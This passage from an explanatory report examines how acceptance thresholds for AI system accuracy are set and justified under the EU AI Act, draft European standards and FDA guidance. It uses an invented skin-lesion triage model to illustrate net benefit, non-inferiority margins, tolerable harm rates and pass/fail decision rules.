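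| Article 9(8) | Define metrics and thresholds, then test | Fix the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity before running the model on the 10,000 photographs |
| Article 13 | Tell deployers what accuracy to expect and what could change it | State a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 88%, and warn about blurred photographs |
| Article 15 | Achieve and declare an "appropriate" level of accuracy | Argue that these values are good enough for urgent referral |
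| Annex IV | Document the tests and justify the metrics | Explain why it chose sensitivity over overall accuracy |

### "Appropriate" accuracy

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life, and sets no numerical thresholds for any of them. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

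In the Act, "accuracy" has a broader meaning than the metric of that name. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite the Commission's request to the standards bodies, which defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. The company can therefore declare sensitivity and specificity instead of the share of cases that the model classified correctly (88.0%).

The Act's preamble slightly clarifies "appropriate". It ties the level of accuracy to the intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", in the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*. If rival products found 95% of melanomas with no more false alarms, a provider would struggle to defend finding only 70%. The state of the art is a much less useful guide for a new kind of product with no rivals.

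Deployers and authorities receive different information. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for use must include the level of accuracy "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested and validated", along with its metrics and any known circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate". Read literally, the phrase about accuracy could require the provider to disclose its acceptance threshold. A provider could also read it as covering only the test results. Deployers would then learn, for example, that sensitivity was 90%, but not the minimum the provider would have accepted.

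The provider gives a fuller account in the technical documentation, which it prepares for authorities and for notified bodies, the organisations that carry out outside assessments. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires test logs, signed and dated test reports, and a description of why the metrics are appropriate. It has no matching requirement for the thresholds. The provider may have to explain them when it describes its risk management or its design trade-offs, but it could still explain in detail why it chose sensitivity as a metric and write almost nothing about why it set the threshold at 85%.

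### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, originally due in August 2026
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as the triage software, originally due in August 2027

The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, confirms both dates. The amendment attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

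If the company sells the first copy of a product in the EU before August 2028, the high-risk rules will apply to that product only once the company significantly changes its design. It isn't obvious whether retraining the network on new photographs would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The amendment also allows the Commission to limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 where the law on a type of product already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Medical devices could qualify, so the company can't yet be sure that Article 9(8) will apply to it in full.

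Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". This is true of the wording on thresholds, since the amendment did not change Articles 9 and 15. However, the power to set aside duties for whole groups of products could make a real difference.

### What the draft European standards cover

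The Act relies on harmonised standards to explain how to meet its general duties. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission then reviews each standard and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission, citation creates a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must treat a system that follows the standard as lawful unless they can prove otherwise. Providers may ignore the standards, but they must then describe their own solutions in the technical documentation.

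The draft most relevant to thresholds is prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went out for comment in May 2026. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Management must have a policy for setting the criteria. The draft has separate procedures for residual risk from individual hazards and for overall residual risk, and a chapter on test plans and test reports.

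This would improve on a report with no criteria, but a criterion can be objective without being strict. A limit of one missed melanoma in three is as easy to check as a limit of one in ten. An annex on the objective evidence behind the criteria could help to distinguish a defensible limit from a lenient one, but the annex is informative, so providers don't have to follow it.

Standards on accuracy and robustness are much further behind. In May 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project record from the German standards body, listed both as the subject of prEN 18229-2. The DIN record for a 2026 draft with the same number still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but its abstract describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from an EU-backed project that supports standards experts, gives the title as "Transparency", so the German title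 is probably out of date. DIN dates the draft's edition January 2027, and anyone relying on the German title would wrongly expect a draft on accuracy then.

Accuracy and robustness now have separate projects, which DIN lists as Part 4 and Part 5. Both began on 4 August 2026, and neither DIN record lists a draft. Other parts of the programme have moved faster, including logging, in CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), and cybersecurity, in CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026).

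| Draft | Subject | Latest status in the records |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Out for comment since May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Out for comment since 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (formerly accuracy and robustness) | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
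| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Out for comment since 7 May 2026 |

The accuracy project began only 16 months before the first group of high-risk duties takes effect. In that time the committee must write a draft, consult on it and get it approved, and the Commission must review the result. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European Parliament's timeline shows that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of them, on quality management.

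The finished standard is also unlikely to contain a pass mark. StandICT.eu describes Part 4 as "not specific to any particular sector", and an acceptable score depends on the use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standards to support procedure but leave value judgements to providers and, ultimately, enforcement agencies. They doubt that two more specialised documents in preparation, on computer vision and on language, will settle such questions either.

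### A number for one device

The FDA also released general draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. Morrison Foerster (2025) summarise it as recommendations on what to submit for marketing review and how to design, develop, deploy and maintain a device. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* emphasises validation across representative populations, early attention to bias, and monitoring after release. The FDA draft doesn't set a general pass mark. The final version is on the "B-list" of the FDA's guidance agenda, for documents it will publish if resources permit.

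A companion document, already final, covers predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future updates and how it will check them. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, explains that such a plan can spare the manufacturer a new application for certain changes. The FDA finalised the guidance in December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) describes the reissued version. The triage company could use such a plan to cover retraining on photographs from a new camera and to state the sensitivity and specificity that the retrained model must reach. The AI Act similarly requires the instructions for use to list any changes that the provider determined in advance.

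IDx-DR is an example of a device with public performance goals. This software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and tells a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the main trial that year in *npj Digital Medicine*. They set goals for sensitivity and specificity beforehand and enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites.

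| | Goal | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

A clinic learns much more from these figures than from the statement that the FDA authorised the device. Specificity was comfortably above its goal, and its whole interval lies above the goal too. Sensitivity was only about two points above its goal, and its interval extends below 85%, so the trial doesn't rule out a true sensitivity slightly under the goal. A clinic can also see that the developers planned for up to 15% of cases to go undetected, and can decide whether its patients return often enough to tolerate that. The goals don't apply to skin lesions, where a missed case has different consequences.

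Outside regulated products, American guidance is less specific. NIST published its TEVV-Athlon draft (AI 200-2), on test, evaluation, verification and validation, in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. The draft describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. In the triage example, an Event might be the run on 10,000 photographs, and a Block might concern missed melanomas. NIST designed the method to suit systems from simple statistical models to agents, so each organisation must decide for itself what result is good enough.

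### Who should set the numbers?

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that general standards should fix the process and standards for each sector should set the numbers. The process includes the types of test, the documents and the duty to report uncertainty. Their main reason is that any single number would be too strict for content moderation or too lax for medical diagnosis.

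Their example is close to the triage model. A general standard on robustness would define tests of calibration and of performance on unfamiliar data. A clinical standard would refer to those tests, set a minimum sensitivity and specificity over a stated range of prevalence, and require the model to stay calibrated across demographic groups. A rail standard could use the same tests with different limits, and laboratories could reuse their tools and expertise. Bisconti has a stake in this system, since StandICT.eu lists him as a chair among the experts working on prEN 18229-2, but the argument is convincing on its merits. The doctors who discussed ADNEX could not agree on one cut-off for a single operation, so a committee is very unlikely to agree on one for all of AI.

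The objection is that firms will follow the process but choose metrics and thresholds that are easy to meet. Suppose a company requires a negative predictive value of at least 97% because patients need to know whether they can trust an all-clear, which was a reasonable justification in the NHS evaluation of DERM. The company sets the threshold before the test, signs and dates the report, and declares the result to deployers. On the triage test set, a model that missed 80 of the 200 melanomas but raised no more false alarms than the triage model would score 99.1% and pass.

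An authority could still decide that this model's accuracy was not "appropriate" and fine the company. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). But if the company had followed a cited standard that prescribes only a process, the presumption of conformity could leave the authority to prove that the accuracy was too low, which is harder than finding that a document is missing. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, lists the suitability of accuracy thresholds among the items that need a contextual assessment rather than a yes-or-no answer.

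The objection is weaker for medical devices, because a notified body examines the evidence before sale and can challenge a lenient threshold. It is much stronger for many Annex III uses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that providers may assess their own conformity in most cases. A company that sells software for screening job applicants could therefore set a lenient threshold, and no outsider would have to review it before the product reached employers. Recruitment also has no regulator like the FDA with a history of judging error rates.

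Sector standards could close this gap, but they still need to be written. The 2026 amendment obliges the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product law. Those standards would be a natural place for numerical thresholds, but the amendment doesn't require them to include any. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that sector authorities and digital authorities may each assume that the other is checking a particular control. Where nobody yet knows a suitable threshold, they suggest a staged release, in which the provider gives more people access only as monitoring shows that the system is working safely.

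A threshold from a sector body can also be too easy to meet. The model that misses 80 of 200 melanomas would also meet the 99% negative predictive value that NHS England's evaluation suggested as a target. A general standard could catch some of these cases without setting any numbers by requiring providers to publish each threshold with the reason for it, and to report the score a trivial system, such as software that never flags anyone, would get on the same metric.

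## Deriving an acceptance threshold

Since the law and the draft standards leave the threshold to the provider, the provider has to justify it in the report. The justification can be based on the consequences of errors, current practice, a tolerable rate of harm, the state of the art, or agreement among those affected. These approaches need different inputs and can lead to different thresholds for the same model. Many testers give no justification. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 126 studies of diagnostic tests, only 12% of which reported a statistical test of any hypothesis related to their aim.

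Applying the arguments to the triage example requires figures for present practice. Suppose that without software the practices' doctors would urgently refer 160 of the 200 melanomas and 1,470 of the 9,800 benign lesions. These figures are invented, like the others in this section's example.

### The costs of errors

Net benefit puts the gain from cases found and the harm from false alarms on one scale:

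net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold probability, the lowest risk of melanoma at which a referral is worthwhile. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare the formula to a trader's profit, with true positives as income, false positives as spending in a foreign currency, and t / (1 − t) as the exchange rate. As in the ADNEX example, a threshold of 10% treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless intervention.

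If a missed melanoma is considered as bad as 50 needless referrals (*w* = 50), the exchange rate is 1/50 and t is about 2%. The triage model's net benefit is then 0.0180 − 0.1176 / 50 = 0.0156 per patient, which is equivalent to finding 156 melanomas in 10,000 patients with no needless referrals.

| Needless referrals as bad as one missed melanoma | Threshold probability | Triage model | Refer everyone | Refer nobody |
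|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | −0.0055 | −0.1760 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.0156 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.0178 | 0.0180 | 0 |

At 5 to 1, referring nobody scores better than using the model, and at 500 to 1, referring everyone scores slightly better. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows how to find the break-even points from the counts. A model beats referring nobody only if its precision is above t, and beats referring everyone only if the rate of disease among unflagged patients is below t. The triage model's precision of 13.3% gives the break-even weight of about 6.5 to 1 found earlier. Among its unflagged patients, 0.23% have melanoma, which gives the other break-even weight of about 431 to 1. People who disagree about the weight can therefore all prefer the model to both extremes if their weights are between about 6.5 and 431.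 A weight of 50 is defensible, since Vickers and colleagues consider threshold probabilities below 2% or 3% plausible for skin cancer biopsies.

Beating both extremes is a low standard. At 50 to 1 and a specificity of 88%, a model that found only 28 of the 200 melanomas would meet it. The doctors' net benefit of 0.0131 is a more useful minimum. But a model that found only 155 melanomas, five fewer than the doctors, would still pass because it would raise 294 fewer false alarms. Anyone who finds that trade-off unacceptable needs a separate limit on missed melanomas.

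The calculation also rests on several assumptions:

- Every missed melanoma does the same harm, and so does every false alarm. In reality the 1,500th false alarm may do more harm than the 100th, because by then the urgent queue is full and patients with melanoma are waiting in it.
- The practices will see the same prevalence as the test, 2%.
- The cut-off stays where it is. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, a practice that believes in 50 to 1 should refer at a predicted risk of 2%, whatever cut-off the company chose.
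- Using the software costs nothing. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 1,000, the analyst subtracts 0.001 from the net benefit.

Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if t has no basis in the real harms and benefits of the action.

### Comparison with present practice

The triage model finds more melanomas than the doctors and raises fewer false alarms, so comparing it with them doesn't require weighing missed melanomas against false alarms. More often, a new system is cheaper or faster but possibly a little worse, and the buyer must decide how much worse it may be. Drug regulators call this largest acceptable loss the non-inferiority margin. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a new treatment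 passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference (new minus old) lies above the negative of the margin.

The result depends on whom the software has to match. The table compares the software with three baselines on the same 200 melanomas. The middle row uses the earlier example of doctors who can overrule it.

| Baseline | Melanomas referred | Software minus baseline (95% interval) |
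|---|---|---|
| Typical doctor, unaided | 160 (80%) | +10 points (+4 to +16) |
| Doctors who can overrule the software | 167 (83.5%) | +6.5 points (+0.3 to +12.7) |
| Best doctor, unaided | 190 (95%) | −5 points (−9.5 to −0.5) |

With a margin of 5 points, the software passes against the typical doctor and fails against the best one. With a margin of 10 points, it passes against both, although the last interval shows that it is worse than the best doctor. A product can therefore be "non-inferior" and still be worse than its comparator, and FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes this case among its examples.

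Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is with an average person or the best one. For the practices, the right comparison is with the doctor the patient would otherwise see, who is rarely the best. The best doctor's lead is also partly luck. If 20 doctors each had an 80% chance of spotting each of 200 melanomas, the top score would be about 85%. The baseline of doctors using the software helps with a different decision, whether to let doctors overrule its flags. In the example, overruling causes 13 more melanomas to be missed, but it might also spare many people a needless referral, so the comparison must include false alarms.

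The threshold also depends on the software's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year. Software that replaced those checks would have to outperform dermatologists, while software that only supplemented visits to a general practitioner could be less accurate. They add that triage software can sometimes be acceptable even if it performs worse than the existing procedure. Korevaar and colleagues instead expect a triage test to have high sensitivity, and give the example of a useful test with 99.9% sensitivity and only 30% specificity. Both can be right, because the threshold depends on whether anyone looks again at the patients the software doesn't flag.

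The drug regulators' method for choosing a margin doesn't work well for triage. The FDA starts from the old drug's whole advantage over a placebo, which is the largest margin that still shows the new drug has any effect. It then uses clinical judgement to choose a smaller margin that preserves enough of that advantage. Trials typically aim to preserve at least half, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014). In the triage example, the nearest thing to a placebo is referring the same number of patients at random, which would find about 33 melanomas. The doctors find 127 more, so software that found only 96 of the 200 melanomas would preserve half their advantage. No practice would accept that, so the margin would have to come almost entirely from clinical judgement. Some researchers start from precedent instead. The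 trial protocol *Ultra-low dose of rituximab in rheumatoid arthritis* uses the same margin as three earlier trials in which it wasn't clearly explained, though it also gives its own reasons.

A comparison also needs a reliable baseline. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that the method assumes a well-established standard, so if nobody has measured how many melanomas the doctors miss, matching them proves little. A poor test also tends to make the two sides look alike. If all the test lesions were easy, for example, the software and the doctors would both score near 100%. Such flaws make it harder to show that a treatment is better, but easier to conclude wrongly that it is no worse. The EMA draft therefore calls for evidence that the trial could have detected a difference. It also says that meeting the margin does not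 settle whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

Small losses can add up over successive updates, which drug researchers call biocreep. Suppose the company compares each new version only with the previous one and uses a 5-point margin. In a large enough test, a version that is 3 points worse will easily pass. After five such updates, sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 75%, below the doctors' 80%, even though each version was found non-inferior to the one before it.

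Gladstone and Vach estimated the risk from the margins of 174 trials, but had to assume how many candidate treatments are truly worse than the standard. If 69% are, then in the median trial a treatment that passed had a 56% chance of being worse. If only half are worse, the average chance is 36%. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption, but in both cases the margins removed only some of the inferior treatments. Poorly run trials add to the risk. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

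The remedy is to keep the original reference point. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the first drug's trials against placebo. The triage company could likewise hold every version to the limits it set for the first one.

### A tolerable rate of harm

Safety engineers derive acceptance thresholds from the harm. British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In practice, engineers treat some risks as intolerable whatever the benefit and some as too small to act on. Between those levels, they must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. A second principle, from French railways, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

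The British principle is stricter than net benefit. Suppose a lower cut-off would find four more melanomas but cause 240 more false alarms, or 60 for each melanoma. At 50 to 1 this reduces net benefit, so the practices would leave the cut-off alone. But 60 is not grossly more than 50, so under the British principle they should lower it. A model that meets its limit may therefore still not be good enough if an improvement is available whose drawbacks don't grossly outweigh its benefits. The principle's weakness is that "grossly" has no fixed value.

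Doctors use something like the French principle for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Korevaar and colleagues explain that doctors commonly accept a way of ruling it out without imaging if no more than 3% of the patients it clears have a clot in the next three months. The 3% is the failure rate after a negative angiogram, an X-ray of the lung's blood vessels. A method that is as safe overall as the current one can still leave some people worse off. In the triage example, the software finds 30 melanomas that a typical doctor would miss, but misses 10 that the doctor would find.

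To turn a rate of harm into a required error rate, the practices need to know how often an error leads to the harm:

highest miss rate = tolerable harm rate / (prevalence × chance that a miss causes the harm)

Suppose one missed melanoma in ten spreads because of the delay. The doctors miss 40 melanomas in 10,000 patients, so the delay harms four patients. If the practices want no more than three harmed, the highest acceptable miss rate is 0.0003 / (0.02 × 0.10) = 15%, and sensitivity must be at least 85%.

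The chance that a miss causes harm is the hardest input to measure, and the required sensitivity depends heavily on it. If one miss in five led to spread, the required sensitivity would be 92.5%, and if one in twenty did, it would be 70%. The required sensitivity also falls as prevalence falls. In a clinic where only 1% of lesions were melanomas, the same limit would allow the software to miss 30% of them. The number of patients harmed would be no higher, but each person with melanoma would be worse protected. A limit per patient assessed therefore needs a second limit per patient with the disease.

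A limit on false alarms can be derived from how many positive results can be acted on. Korevaar and colleagues describe a study of rules for diagnosing streptococcal throat infections in children, 35% of whom had the infection. The researchers set the minimum sensitivity at 85%, so that about 30 of every 100 children would correctly get antibiotics. They wanted no more than 40 prescriptions per 100 children. That left 10 for the 65 children without the infection, which gave a minimum specificity of 85%. One rule reached both minimums, but its confidence intervals extended below them, so no rule passed.

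The practices can do the same with urgent appointments. If dermatologists can see one in six of the patients assessed, there are 1,667 appointments for every 10,000 patients. Even if all 200 people with melanoma take one, 1,467 are left for false alarms, which is enough for 15% of the benign lesions. The minimum specificity is therefore also 85%.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that a public authority should fix the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests a system. It compares this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours, and with speed limits, which imply that society tolerates some deaths in exchange for mobility. The framework splits this acceptable rate among the conditions in which a system can fail, weighted by how common each one is. In the triage example, if a tenth of photographs are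 as blurred as those in the earlier test, where the model missed 19% of melanomas, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 19% = 10.9%, within the limit of 15%.

Such a budget forces people to consider the combined risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the safety frameworks that developers of the most advanced models use mostly judge risks one at a time, and that criteria for the combined risk are often absent or implicit.

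Levy and Perl's example of an emergency braking system for cars shows that borrowing a tolerable failure rate from another field is risky. They take one failure in a billion operating hours from aviation, but their test measures failures per altered image. To compare the two, they would need to know how many relevant images the car processes in an hour. Confirming a rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence would also take about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples under the statistical bound they propose. That is too many to test, so the rate is of little use as an acceptance threshold.

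### The state of the art

A provider can also justify a threshold by what comparable products achieve. This works best when several products have been evaluated on the same test. A minimum based only on the best sensitivity on the market could reject the better product, because that sensitivity may come with lower specificity. In the NHS evaluation described earlier, DERM marked 93% of melanomas, compared with the 85% the practices would accept, but its specificity was only 82% and it was tested on different patients. If both systems kept their error rates among the practices' patients, DERM would find about six more melanomas than the triage model and raise about 600 more false alarms. DERM would be the better choice only if a missed melanoma were worse than about 100 false alarms.

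Matching the state of the art also does not show that the harm is tolerable. If every product on the market misses a third of melanomas, that does not justify accepting a new one that misses as many.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, combine the state of the art with the provider's own claim. Their formula is for the robustness of generative AI systems under the EU AI Act:

threshold = the higher of (domain floor) and (claimed level − tolerance)

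The floor comes from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once one exists. The claimed level comes from the provider's technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest drop from that level that the provider declares acceptable. If the floor for the triage model is a sensitivity of 85%, the provider claims 90%, and the tolerance is 3 points, the threshold is 87%.

The second part of the formula helps catch deterioration. Paul and Nandy audited an advisory chatbot whose rate of false answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% in six weeks as its operator rebuilt the document collection it drew on. A limit tied to the original claim would catch such a change even if 7.1% still met the floor.

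The formula is much weaker as a way of deciding what is good enough, because the provider controls two of its three inputs. If the company claimed 86% instead of 90%, the threshold would fall from 87% to 85% with no change in the software. A tolerance of 10 points would also lower it to 85%. Only the floor protects patients from a provider that makes a low claim, and somebody has to decide whether to set it at the best published score, the average or something lower. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the floor and the tolerance currently rest on expert judgement. They want the provider to record every input with its source, so that an assessor can contest it.

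Recording the inputs is better than giving an unexplained number, but an assessor can contest a floor only if they have their own view of what it should be. It would be better for a regulator or professional body to set the floor, and for the deployer to agree the tolerance in the purchase contract, because the deployer's patients bear the consequences of a decline. The provider could still promise more.

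### Agreement among those affected

When the harms are hard to quantify, the people concerned can agree on a threshold directly. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of active pulmonary tuberculosis screening during detention admission*, a World Health Organization consensus meeting in 2014 decided that a screening test for tuberculosis should have a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 70%. Researchers can now compare any new test with these minimums.

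The acceptance threshold depends on who is consulted. For streptococcal throat infections, the study that required a sensitivity of 85% relied on experts who considered 80% to 90% sufficient. But Korevaar and colleagues also cite a survey in which 67 of 84 paediatricians were willing to miss no more than 5% of infections, which implies a sensitivity of at least 95%. The survey did not include parents, whose children would take the unnecessary antibiotics or go without necessary ones. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends discussing the risk threshold with clinical experts and patient focus groups before the analysis. According to the paper, this will probably produce a range of values, since one threshold is unlikely to suit every patient and clinic.

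Most patients can react to a concrete proposal, even though few can say what sensitivity they want. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) describes an algorithm that proposes ways of deploying AI and asks each stakeholder only whether the proposal is acceptable. A proposal can be a mixture, such as sending 90% of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a more robust one. A mixture may satisfy people who would each reject one of the models if it were used alone.

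The practices could put the same kind of question to patients, doctors and dermatologists without using the algorithm: "In 10,000 patients, the software misses 30 melanomas and sends 1,470 people to the urgent clinic needlessly. Is that acceptable?" They would then vary the numbers until everyone said yes or it became clear that no proposal could satisfy everyone. Unanimity gives each participant a veto, which protects minorities but also lets one person block a system that would help many others. Mixtures are also a problem in medicine, because chance would decide which patients got the riskier model.

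### Who should decide

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider an acceptance threshold a value judgement about how much harm is tolerable. They argue that nobody can assess it separately from how the tester selected, balanced and measured the metrics. A sensitivity of 85% is a strict requirement if the test includes many early melanomas and a lenient one if most are large and dark.

They also ask whether every relevant group has to meet the threshold. Suppose 20 of the 200 melanomas were in patients with dark skin, and the triage model found 12 of them and 168 of the other 180. Its overall sensitivity would still be 90%, but only 60% for patients with dark skin and 93% for the others. A company that set only an overall threshold would have accepted this gap, perhaps without noticing.

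If the threshold is a value judgement, a statistician can work out what follows from a tolerable rate of harm but has no special authority to choose that rate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want the people who make these choices to do so deliberately, involve several disciplines and express disagreement openly. Levy and Perl go further and conclude that developers must not set the acceptable failure rate.

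Levy and Perl are right that the provider shouldn't decide alone, because it gains from a lenient threshold and doesn't bear the harm. But an authority that had to fix a rate for every use of AI would be slow, and it would know less than the practices about their patients and their urgent clinic. For the triage model, the practices should set the threshold together with patients and dermatologists, and the company should adopt it before the test, as EU law will require. A regulator should be able to reject it as too lenient. If small practices lack the time or skill for this, a professional body could set the threshold for all of them.

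### A justification for the triage model

A justification should be short enough for a practice manager to read, and it should contain none of the model's results, because the company adopts it before the test. An invented one could read as follows:

The software will decide which patients with a worrying skin lesion go to the urgent clinic, and doctors will not overrule its flags. The practices require a sensitivity for melanoma of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 85%, at a cut-off that the company fixes before the test. The minimum sensitivity is based on the harm of missed melanomas. A group of doctors, dermatologists and patients will accept at most 3 patients in 10,000 whose melanoma spreads because of a miss, compared with about 4 now. This assumes that 2% of lesions are melanomas and that one miss in ten leads to spread. If one miss in five led to spread, the minimum would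 have to be 92.5%, so the group will review it after a year of follow-up. The minimum specificity is based on the capacity of the urgent clinic, which can see one in six of the patients assessed. Software that only just met both minimums would find 170 melanomas in 10,000 patients, 10 more than doctors find now, with the same number of false alarms (1,470). A product already on sale has found 93% of melanomas in other patients, but its specificity of 82% would overfill the clinic, so the group did not adopt its sensitivity as the minimum. One patient wanted a minimum sensitivity of 90%, and the group has recorded her objection. Every later version must meet both minimums, even if it performs better than the version before it.

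## Reaching a verdict and testing whether a threshold is arbitrary

The practices require the triage model to have a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 85%. The company measured a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 88.0%. Both figures meet the minimum, but either could be off by chance, so the verdict should depend on each figure's whole confidence interval.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

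A decision rule that allows for sampling error has three outcomes:

- **Pass** if the whole 95% interval is on the acceptable side of the threshold.
- **Fail** if the whole interval is on the unacceptable side.
- **Inconclusive** if the threshold is inside the interval.

Specificity passes easily, with an interval from 87.3% to 88.6%. The verdict on sensitivity depends on how the interval is calculated. The model passes with Wilson's interval, which starts at 85.1%, but the result is inconclusive with the exact interval, which starts at 84.98%. The table shows the verdict for each possible count.

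| Melanomas found, out of 200 | Wilson's method | Exact method |
|---|---|---|
| 181 or more | pass | pass |
| 180 | pass | inconclusive |
| 161 to 179 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 160 | fail | inconclusive |
| 159 or fewer | fail | fail |

The triage model found exactly 180. A model with a true sensitivity of 85% would find 180 or more slightly over 2.5% of the time. Both methods are defensible. A 90% interval is also defensible, and the model would pass with it under either method. The company therefore has to fix both the method and the confidence level in advance, and a buyer should treat this model as borderline whatever the company chose.

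The rule often fails good models when the test is small. With 200 melanomas and Wilson's method, a model with a true sensitivity of 90% has about a 56% chance of passing. The company would need about 470 melanomas to raise that chance to 90%.

Robustness claims follow the same rule. In the test with blurred photographs, sensitivity fell by 9 points, with an interval from about 4 to 14. If the practices tolerate a loss of 5 points, the result is inconclusive even though the measured loss is nearly twice that, because a true loss between 4 and 5 points is plausible. About 300 melanomas with the same pattern of results would be enough for a clear fail. If the tolerance is 10 points, the result is also inconclusive, and the company would need about 4,700 melanomas to show that a loss of 9 points is within the limit.

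Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) plan to use a weaker rule in *AgentStripes*. They will accept a hypothesis if the interval excludes zero effect and the best estimate reaches the smallest effect that matters. By that rule, the blur test would show that the loss exceeds 5 points. The rule is reasonable for a research finding, but using it to accept products would pass some on weak evidence.

The practices should decide in advance what to do if a result is inconclusive. They could refuse to buy until there is more evidence, or run a limited trial in which a doctor checks every unflagged lesion. If the company doubles the number of melanomas and tests again, a model with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% has about a 4% probability of passing, up from 2.5%. Planning both tests from the start and using intervals of about 97% each time brings that probability back to 2.5%.

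More test cases don't help if the necessary evidence is missing. In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) ask evaluators to declare criteria before testing, each specific enough to check against a single response with "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". *AgentStripes* also allows for an undetermined result. It gives a released version of an AI agent a level from 0 to 7 "stripes", according to how well its developers have built in safeguards. When Naik and colleagues applied it to 30 public agents, 12 received a range, such as 0 to 1, instead of a single level because the language models that judged them had not seen the necessary files. Repeating the same assessment wouldn't supply those files, so the evaluators would need to show them to the judges.

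### When there are several criteria

The practices require the model to meet both minimums. This prevents a good result on one criterion from compensating for a bad result on another, but it also rejects more good models as the number of criteria grows. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing each of eight independent criteria, it passes all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). It would need a 98.7% chance on each to pass all eight 90% of the time. Criteria are often related, so a model that passes one is more likely to pass the others, which raises the true figure above 43%. Larger tests, fewer criteria and looser thresholds all reduce the number of good models rejected, but looser thresholds also let worse models through.

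Testers who run many tests often apply a correction, which makes each test stricter to limit the chance of a false result somewhere in the set. They don't need this correction to protect against false passes if a model must pass every criterion. A model that is unacceptable on at least one criterion has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing that criterion, so its chance of passing all of them can't be higher.

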